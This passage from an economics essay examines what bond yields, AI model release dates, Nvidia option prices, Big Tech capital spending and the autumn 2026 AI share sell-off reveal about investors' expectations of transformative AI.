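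But those traders need other investors to change their minds while money still matters. Chow and colleagues think this objection applies only to people who expect AI to destroy humanity overnight and doubt that markets are efficient. It seems to apply more widely, because investors might take AI seriously only a few months before it transforms the economy, leaving traders little time to spend their profits.

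The wait is also risky. A trader might short a 30-year inflation-linked bond that yields 1.6% and makes a single payment at the end. If the yield rises to 4.6%, the price falls by 58% and the trader makes a large profit. But if the yield first drops to 0.6%, the price rises by 34%, and the trader may have to close the position at a loss, as in Shleifer and Vishny's example with German bonds.

Someone who borrows can gain even if other investors never come to agree with them, as in Yudkowsky's bet with Caplan. If they think there is a 50% chance of extinction next year and can borrow 10 dollars at zero interest, they expect to repay 5 dollars on average. But lenders want collateral or a steady income, and few people can borrow as cheaply as the US government. A small group with strong views about AI can therefore do little to move a market worth trillions of dollars. The yield mostly reflects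 the beliefs of large investors, who may not be the best informed.

### Bond yields around AI releases

Those investors may not be thinking about transformative AI. The level of yields can't show whether they are, because a trader who has never considered AI and one who has dismissed it will pay the same price for a bond. Andrews and Farboodi instead examined whether yields move in response to AI news. The July 2026 version of their study covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

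Long-term yields fell around these releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. TIPS yields fell too. The declines began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because outside testers had early access to some models.

Andrews and Farboodi separated good news about AI progress from bad using the Metaculus question on general AI that requires a system to assemble a model car. The median forecast moved earlier around 17 releases, which suggests faster progress than forecasters had expected, and later around the other 13. Yields fell clearly only around the releases where the forecast moved earlier.

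With so few releases, the pattern could be a coincidence. One test compared the actual release dates with 5,000 sets of dates drawn at random from the same years. Another kept the dates but shifted the yield data by up to 199 trading days in either direction, so it left out releases after July 7, 2025. The table shows how often chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme, corrected for testing many bonds at once.

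| Releases | Test | 15 days before to 15 after | 30 days before to 30 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Random dates | 3.9% | 13.2% |
| All | Shifted yields | 8.0% | 15.0% |
| Faster progress | Random dates | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| Faster progress | Shifted yields | 3.0% | 12.0% |
| Slower progress | Random dates | 97.6% | 74.4% |
| Slower progress | Shifted yields | 100% | 100% |

Researchers usually call a result significant if the figure is below 5%. The evidence is much stronger for the shorter period. Andrews and Farboodi tried two periods, and correcting for this doubles the smaller figure in each row. For all releases together, that gives about 8% on the first test and 16% on the second, so the overall fall in yields is less certain than it first appears. The result for faster progress is stronger, at 1.4% and 6% after the same correction.

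A clear result in one group and none in the other does not prove that the groups differ. A more direct test ranked the releases by how far the Metaculus date moved and by how far yields moved. Over the shorter period, earlier dates went with lower yields, and chance would produce a link at least that strong only 0.3% of the time. Over the longer period, chance would produce a link at least as strong as the one observed 44% of the time.

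The falls around the "faster" releases also remained when Andrews and Farboodi dropped any three release dates, controlled for economic news and stock-market volatility, or looked at each part of the sample separately, though some were no longer statistically significant. The study still makes it harder to argue that bond traders ignore AI completely.

### Why would good news about AI lower yields?

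Interest rates fell around AI model releases, the opposite of what Chow and colleagues predicted. If their theory is right, the average release made investors expect either less growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome, meaning extinction or limitless abundance. Using a simple model with a risk aversion of 2, Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points.

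Over 30 releases, those numbers add up to about 1.5 percentage points of growth or 2.9 points of yearly probability. The second total is hard to believe as the whole explanation, because the yearly chance must have been at least 2.9% at some point to fall by that much. A 2.9% yearly chance that money becomes worthless adds about three points to a yield. The 30-year real yield was only 1.6% at the end of 2022, so without that chance it would have been about −1.4%. Investors could instead have become more worried between releases and calmer around them, but there is no obvious reason why they would.

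Ordinary Treasury bonds with about nine years or more to run rose in price relative to TIPS around the releases. As explained earlier, a change in the probability that money will lose all value cannot by itself change this relative price, so the rise suggests that investors also lowered their forecasts of long-run inflation.

Andrews and Farboodi discuss three explanations that do not require investors to expect slower growth. Workers who fear for their wages may buy safe bonds, as in Maresca's 2026 model. Wealthy people save a larger share of their income, so if AI makes them richer, more money may flow into bonds. Or investors may expect AI to raise tax revenue and make US government debt safer.

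The price of insurance against a US government default hardly changed around the releases, which counts against the last explanation. But PIMCO's *Does AI raise or lower neutral rates* reports results that could fit it. The paper tracks the real interest rate that markets expect for a five-year period starting in five years' time. From January 2023, that rate rose by about one percentage point overall but fell by about one point on 43 release days combined. About half of the fall in long-term yields came from the extra return that investors demand for locking up their money. That extra return could shrink if investors saw government finances as more secure, or if they simply wanted more safe assets.

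None of these explanations accounts for the lack of a rise around disappointing releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that those releases were not really bad news. On another Metaculus question, about whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, the forecast probability rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points even around the "slower" releases, compared with 1.3 points around the "faster" ones. Most of this evidence comes from 2022 and 2023, because the forecast later rose above 95% and had little room to move.

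### Models that anyone can download

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) extends an earlier version of the study to 47 models, including 23 "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and modify. Yields on long-term government bonds fell by about 0.1 points around the typical closed release and rose by about 0.1 points around the typical open one. Across all releases, the effect was close to zero. This pattern is harder to explain by expectations about AI progress.

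If investors were reacting to how fast AI was advancing, the two kinds of release should have had similar effects, since forecasts of when AGI will arrive moved similarly around both. Björkegren also found no clear link between yields and how capable a model was, how far it trailed the best available model or, among open models, whether a Chinese company had made it.

Investors may think open models spread the gains more widely, so that workers and small firms have less need to save. Companies might also borrow more to run open models on their own computers. Or the release dates may have coincided with other news. Björkegren's most reliable finding is the difference between the two groups, since some of his tests could not distinguish the rise around open releases from the general upward trend in yields. Andrews and Farboodi report that their results were similar after they added Meta and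 DeepSeek, whose main models were open. The disagreement may therefore depend on which releases a researcher considers important.

### Yields in 2026

Real yields have risen since Chow and colleagues first made their argument. On March 31, 2026, Halperin put the 30-year real yield at 2.75% and called it the highest in 20 to 25 years. It had risen 1.15 points since the end of 2022, about as much as a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043 would produce in Chow and colleagues' model. But Halperin attributes most of the rise in long-term rates since the pandemic to monetary policy and the fight against inflation, and thinks markets still give little weight to explosive growth within ten years.

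Ordinary Treasury yields were high in December too. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) puts the 10-year yield at 5.02% on December 4 and the two-year yield at 4.8%. Part of the 10-year yield compensates investors for inflation, so the real yield would be about 2.5% if they expected inflation to average 2.5% over the decade, and about 2% if they expected 3%. Inflation cannot fully explain the rise in yields since 2022, because TIPS yields had also risen by March.

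Central bank policy probably explains much of the level of yields. Traders saw a 95% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise its interest rate by a quarter of a percentage point the following week, and they expected two more rises in 2027. The two-year yield depends heavily on such decisions, and it was almost as high as the 10-year yield. The two yields imply an average rate of about 5.1% for the last eight of the ten years, hardly more than for the first two. If investors expected AI to transform the economy in the early 2030s, the theory would predict much higher rates for those later years, unless investors also expected inflation to fall sharply.

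Worries about government debt could also raise long-term rates. BIS's *Progress and peril* (2026) lists weakening public finances among the main risks to the world economy. Investors who worry about a government's debts demand a higher return on its long-term bonds, whether or not those bonds are protected from inflation, so a comparison with TIPS cannot separate this worry from expectations of faster growth. Looking at yields in countries with healthier public finances would help, since an AI boom should raise real rates there too.

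AI can also raise rates before it makes anyone richer, because companies are borrowing to build data centres. Halperin cites a Meta bond issue of around $27 billion and thinks such borrowing is probably pushing rates up already. This can happen even if households don't expect explosive growth, as long as lenders believe that a few large companies will repay them. This explanation is also consistent with the studies of model releases, since news of a better model and news of more borrowing arrive on different days.

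AI's effect on yields is hard to isolate on any single day. On December 4, AI shares fell sharply on news that OpenAI's revenue had stalled, and the 10-year yield dropped from 5.08% to 5.02%. Chow and colleagues' theory could explain the drop if investors had become less hopeful about AI. But a report that morning showed that US employers had unexpectedly cut jobs in November. This led traders to expect fewer interest-rate rises in 2027, which would have lowered yields even without any news about AI.

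## What do AI share prices and investment plans imply?

Investors who become more confident that transformative AI is coming will not necessarily pay more for shares in AI companies. This is true even though the shares seem to be a more direct gauge of AI's prospects than government bonds, since shareholders collect the profits if the technology succeeds.

### Would advanced AI raise share prices?

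Chow and colleagues think it is futile to infer expectations of transformative AI from share prices. Shares are worthless if AI destroys humanity. If AI goes well, governments may still nationalise the most powerful systems, or companies may have promised to cap their profits. The winners may be unlisted companies such as OpenAI. AI could also ruin many existing companies by making what they sell cheap or obsolete.

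Faster growth can also lower share prices, because it raises the return investors require. Suppose dividends grow 2% a year along with the economy, and investors require 5%. A share that will pay $1 next year is worth 1/(0.05 − 0.02), or about $33. AI then raises growth to 3%. If the required return also rises by one point, as logarithmic utility implies, the price stays the same. If it rises by two points, as it would with a γ of 2, the price falls to $25. If it rises by only half a point, the price rises to $40.

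Comparing AI shares with other shares removes some of the effect of discount rates, because a higher required return lowers both. Chipmakers suit this comparison best because they sell to nearly every AI developer, listed or private, so an analyst doesn't have to guess which developer will win. Some of the effect remains because shares in fast-growing companies, which earn more of their profits later, fall further when the required return rises. If it goes from 4% to 6%, a profit due in five years loses 9% of its value and one due in 20 years loses 32%. An analyst also can't infer the chance of extinction from relative prices, because they depend only on futures in which money has value.

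A high relative price is also compatible with very different beliefs. Investors might value a company at $1 trillion because they are certain that its products will be moderately profitable, or because they see a 1% chance of profits worth $100 trillion and a 99% chance of nothing.

### What Nvidia options can reveal

Option prices can help distinguish between such beliefs. One calculation, published online in 2024 when Nvidia's shares cost about $124, used options expiring in December 2026. The right to buy a share at $275 cost $15.00, and the right to buy at $280 cost $14.50. Buying the first and selling the second therefore cost 50 cents and would pay $5 if the share finished above $280, so the risk-neutral probability of that was about 10%. Allowing for interest of 4% a year raises it to 11%.

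Correcting this figure for risk requires an assumption about how well off investors would be if Nvidia's shares more than doubled. If they would be spending 20% more than otherwise, then with a γ of 2 a dollar would be worth about 0.7 times as much to them, and the actual probability would be 15%. If the AI boom had instead cost many of them their jobs, a dollar might be worth 1.5 times as much, and the actual probability would be 8%.

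The same prices also put an upper limit on the implied probability of a much larger rise. If Nvidia's shares had risen tenfold to $1,240, the $280 option would have paid $960. It cost only $14.50, so the risk-neutral probability of a tenfold rise was at most 14.50/960, or about 1.7% after adjusting for interest. If a dollar would be worth only a fifth as much in such a boom, the limit on the actual probability rises to about 8%.

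These estimates are rough because few people traded the options. If each price was off by up to 25 cents, the 10% estimate could be anywhere from zero to 20%. The options also covered only about two and a half years, and a rise in Nvidia's shares need not mean that AI has transformed anything.

### AI shares as insurance

Investors might pay extra for AI shares because they fear being replaced by AI. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models this motive. AI agents wrote all of the paper except the preface and most of an appendix. In the preface, Chen admits that the paper contains errors, including a false proposition about when people would block AI development. The results on share prices do not rely on that proposition.

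In the model, a "singularity" has a small chance of occurring each year and would raise total consumption by 50%. Most of the gain goes to the owners of private AI companies, and the typical investor consumes 25% less. With a risk aversion (γ) of 4, that investor then values an extra dollar about 3.2 times as much. Dividends on listed AI shares also grow to 3.2 times their previous size, while other dividends rise by only 20%, so AI shares pay off when the investor most needs money.

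| Yearly chance of a singularity | Price of AI shares relative to dividends | Price of other shares relative to dividends | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 1.4 |
| 1% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
| 1%, a fifth of them causing extinction | 20.5 | 12.0 | 1.7 |

Most of the doubling at a 1% chance comes from the demand for insurance. If a dollar were worth the same to the investor after a singularity as before, the model's equations would give a ratio of only about 1.2. Without the insurance motive, a ratio of 2 would require a yearly chance of about 4%, so an analyst who ignored that motive would overestimate the probability of a singularity roughly fourfold.

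The argument depends on the typical investor becoming poorer. If AI made most shareholders richer, they would pay less for AI shares than the expected profits justify. The shares would also be poor insurance if private companies or governments took the gains. Chen's evidence is thin. It is mainly the Nasdaq's rise of roughly 50% relative to the S&P 500 since 2015, and Chen acknowledges that faster earnings growth explains part of that rise.

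### From capital spending to economic growth

Companies' spending may be more informative than their share prices, because managers who buy data centres presumably expect to earn the money back. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) uses this reasoning to estimate how productive AI would have to become to justify the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle.

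| Year | Combined spending, billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 155 |
| 2023 | 150 |
| 2024 | 226 |
| 2025 | 381 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 755 |
| 2027 (estimate) | 1,090 |

They assume that a quarter of the companies' equipment wears out each year, and that in 2022 the companies were only replacing it. Spending of $155 billion then implies equipment worth 155/0.25, or $620 billion. In their model, the amount of equipment worth owning is proportional to its productivity. If productivity jumps by a factor *x*, the companies expand their equipment from 620 to 620*x* in the first year while replacing what wears out. They then replace a quarter of the larger total in each of the next three years. Spending over the four years from 2024 to 2027 adds up to $2,452 billion, so

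$$2452=620\,\big[(x-1)+0.25+3\times0.25\,x\big],$$

which gives an *x* of about 2.7. A smaller jump would mean that the companies are losing money on the investment.

The estimate does not depend heavily on the 2027 figure. If spending in 2027 only matched that in 2026, the jump would still be 2.4. Ma (2026) reports in *Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year* that the consultancy Capital Economics expects AI investment to grow more slowly in 2027 and fall in 2028.

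To estimate economic growth from this jump, Wachter and Wachter allow for two more jumps of the same size, one in 2029 and one in 2030, each with a 50% chance.

| Further jumps | Assumed chance | AI's share of output afterwards | Extra GDP growth by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 8% | 5.4 points |
| One | 50% | 19% | 19.7 points |
| Two | 25% | 39% | 58.2 points |

The spending data support only the first jump. Wachter and Wachter gave each later jump a 50% chance because that represents maximum uncertainty, and they assumed that later jumps would be as large as the first. The probability-weighted average of extra growth is then about 26 points. If each later jump had a 10% chance, the average would be about 8.5 points.

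Several other inputs are assumptions too. No company has published a spending plan for 2027, so Wachter and Wachter estimate the $1,090 billion from contracts and other commitments. They calculate the rate at which equipment wears out by assuming that chips last four years. For the years after 2030, they infer a 4% yearly chance of further jumps from the S&P 500's dividend yield, assuming that investors require shares to return five percentage points a year more than safe bonds.

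Even the lowest figure is far above some economists' estimates. Wachter and Wachter contrast their results with Daron Acemoglu's 2024 study, which started from the tasks AI can do and predicted a productivity gain of about 0.7% over ten years.

### Do managers spend on beliefs or on hopes?

The 2.7-fold jump is what managers would have to expect if they were trying to maximise their companies' value. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that managers as a group could be too optimistic, as telecoms companies were when they laid too much fibre in the 1990s. They also point out that in a race to dominate a market, each company may invest as if it will win.

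Companies can even spend heavily on AI without expecting any overall gain. Suppose two companies each own a business worth $500 billion. Either could take $300 billion of the other's business by spending $200 billion on AI, if the other doesn't spend. If both spend, neither takes anything and together they have wasted $400 billion. Each was still right to spend, because holding back would have cost it $300 billion. An analyst who looked only at the spending would infer a productivity boom that neither company expected.

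Wachter and Wachter also repeat the calculation for each company as if it were the only survivor. The implied jump ranges from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. Oracle's shares fell to their lowest price in more than three years on December 4, so investors seem to doubt that its spending will pay off.

Managers may also have personal motives. In *bubbel trubbel* (2026), a recorded conversation between three economists, Paul Krugman jokes that the boom may be "a tech-bro midlife crisis" among billionaires trying to repeat their earlier success. Wachter and Wachter note that managers can also be too cautious, in which case the spending would understate what they believe.

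The source of the money matters too. The European Central Bank found that most of the big US cloud companies spent more on AI in 2026 than their operations brought in, as Croucher (2026) reports in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*. They increasingly borrow to cover the difference. Lenders only need to believe they will be repaid, so their willingness to lend is weak evidence of a productivity boom. Borrowing also makes it easier for managers to gamble, because lenders bear part of the loss if the investment fails.

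### The sell-off of autumn 2026

Nvidia's shares reached a record on October 6, 2026. By November 20, they had fallen 47.5%, compared with 17.9% for the Nasdaq and 11.6% for the S&P 500, according to *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026). Nvidia lost more than $2.5 trillion in market value, which implies a peak of about $5.3 trillion. Even that peak was well below the roughly $6.8 trillion Nvidia would have been worth at the $280 share price in the options example.

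Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, held the largest initial public offering ever on November 19. The shares were priced at $83 and reached $115.10 soon after trading began, but closed at $88.91 the next day. In Chen's model, other AI shares should lose some of their insurance premium once ordinary investors can buy into a leading private company. AI shares did fall after the listing, but too much else happened that week for the fall to be a good test of the model.

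Share prices then partly recovered. By December 1, the S&P 500 was 5.3% below its record and Nvidia about 34% below its own, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia, other AI stocks rise and help Wall Street recover more* (2026). Prices fell again on December 4, with Nvidia down 7.8%, the Nasdaq 2.4% and the S&P 500 1.5%.

News reports and analysts gave four main reasons for the falls:

- **Limits on data centres.** In the November midterm elections, US voters strongly supported halting the construction of new ones.
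- **Credit.** Interest rates were rising while AI companies needed to borrow more.
- **Trouble at Nvidia.** Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over a personal scandal and was reinstated on November 23. Regulators were reportedly examining its accounts, and on December 4 investors learned that it would probably file its quarterly report late, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026).
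- **OpenAI's revenue.** It was nearly 20% below the company's internal target for the fourth quarter, as Xinhua reported.

Huang's resignation cannot explain the whole fall. The figures in Ma's report imply that the S&P 500 was already about 6% below its record on November 8, before he resigned. *Did Jensen Huang Just Pop the AI Bubble?* (Thompson, 2026) reports that other chipmakers had fallen about as far as Nvidia by mid-November.

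None of the four reasons is that AI had stopped improving, and mathematical results published during the sell-off suggest that it was still improving. De Toffoli and Duede's *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* argues that mathematicians cannot learn much from proofs they don't understand, but it also describes how quickly the results arrived. OpenAI released a proof of the Navier-Stokes problem about the motion of fluids in September, and solutions to hundreds of other open questions in October. On October 19, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) described another AI proof, which human experts had managed to understand.

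The biggest result came on November 20, when Nvidia fell 14%, Anthropic 8.5% and the Nasdaq 5.3%. That day, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Independent mathematicians verified the proof by computer the next day, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

If AI share prices mainly tracked the odds of very capable AI, they should have risen that autumn. But investors may have already expected such results, and a proof brings in little revenue. Investors may also disagree about whether a new capability is good for the company that has it. On December 1, after Anthropic said its models had found a theoretical way to attack some encryption, Anthropic's shares fell more than 4%, then rose to 5.2% above the previous day's close.

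### Krugman's verdict and the case for the valuations

In *Pop! Goes the Bubble*, published on November 23, Krugman (2026) called the AI boom a bubble, though less confidently than he had diagnosed the US housing bubble in 2005. Before the sell-off, US shares were worth much more relative to GDP than at the peak of the internet boom, and AI companies made up almost half of the S&P 500. US productivity was growing only slightly faster than its 20-year average.

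Krugman accepts that AI might greatly increase profits, by speeding up growth or by shifting income from workers to owners. He mainly objects that today's leading companies may not capture those profits. He points to growing competition, including from Chinese models that anyone can download and that deliver most of the performance at a fraction of the cost. His verdict is therefore compatible with a high probability that the technology succeeds.

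Thompson makes the case against a bubble, though he says the case for one is not hard to make either. He cites the economist Jason Furman's finding that share prices in the S&P 500 had risen about 135% since the end of 2019, while earnings had risen about 125%. Investors were therefore paying only about 4% more for each dollar of earnings. Nvidia's shares cost less than 13 times its yearly earnings, whereas some favourites of the internet boom had cost several hundred times theirs. More than 95% of the new fibre-optic cable lay unused in the early 2000s, but the price of renting one of Nvidia's older chips rose by more than 50% in the year to November 2026.

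Furman's figures weaken Krugman's comparison with GDP. They suggest that share values had risen relative to GDP since 2019 mostly because profits had grown faster than GDP. So the disagreement is about whether those profits will last.

Accounting rules make AI profits look larger while companies are still building. Suppose Nvidia sells chips for $100 billion that cost it $30 billion to make. It reports a $70 billion profit immediately, but customers who expect the chips to last four years record a cost of only $25 billion in the first year. Together the companies report $45 billion more profit that year, even if the customers have not yet earned anything from the chips. A price of 13 times earnings may therefore be low because investors expect Nvidia's earnings to fall. Nvidia has also invested in its own customers and backed their loans, so part of the demand for its chips depends on its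 own money.

Nouriel Roubini, known for predicting the 2008 financial crisis, argues in *The AI boom is not a bubble* (2026) that concerns about this circular financing are valid but the risk of an unsustainable bubble is exaggerated. In January he forecast that AI would help raise US growth to as much as 4% a year by the end of the decade (Bloomberg, *Roubini Sees AI Boom Offsetting Risks From Trump to Geopolitics*, 2026). Growth that fast would be a great success for the technology, but it would not answer Krugman's objection about who gets the profits.

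Furman offers a different defence in his conversation with Krugman, based on "small probabilities of infinity". He argues that even a small chance of Anthropic taking over the world economy could justify its valuation. A 1% chance was enough for the $1 trillion company described earlier. But if a dollar were worth only a fifth as much in that future, the chance would have to be about 5%, and higher if governments might seize the profits. The argument is also hard to test, because a large enough payoff can justify almost any price.

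Furman does not claim to know whether AI shares are in a bubble. He called Tesla a bubble in April 2017, and its shares have since risen about 2,000%.

### How far did the odds of success fall?

The fall alone reveals little, as the share-price formula from the first section shows. In the starting case, a share costs 30 dollars and will be worth 100 dollars in ten years if the technology succeeds or 10 dollars if it fails. A fall of 47.5%, like Nvidia's, takes the price to 15.75 dollars. Any one of the following changes would explain that fall.

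| What investors changed their minds about | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the technology succeeds | 38% | 15% |
| Value of the share after a success | 100 dollars | 45 dollars |
| Yearly return they require | 4% | 10.9% |

If the half of the S&P 500 outside AI had stayed level, the AI half would have fallen by only about a quarter on average, so chipmakers fell much further than most other AI companies. Investors seem to have singled out the companies that depend most directly on new data centres, which fits the reported worries about construction limits and borrowing costs. If they had instead required higher returns on everything, shares outside AI should have fallen sharply too.

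There was also little sign that demand had collapsed. Croucher reports that Nvidia's quarterly revenue had more than doubled in a year to $115.8 billion. South Korea's exports doubled to a record in November, largely because of computer chips. Croucher attributes the sell-off to how companies finance AI rather than to the technology itself. That seems the better explanation, although weak sales at OpenAI could also mean that AI is less useful to customers than investors had hoped.

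Nvidia's price in late November may also have been no more accurate than its price in early October. The two prices differ by a factor of about 1.9, so both could have been efficient by Black's definition, even for the same company. The shares then regained about a quarter of their loss in the eleven days to December 1, and a chief executive's return was one of the main reasons.
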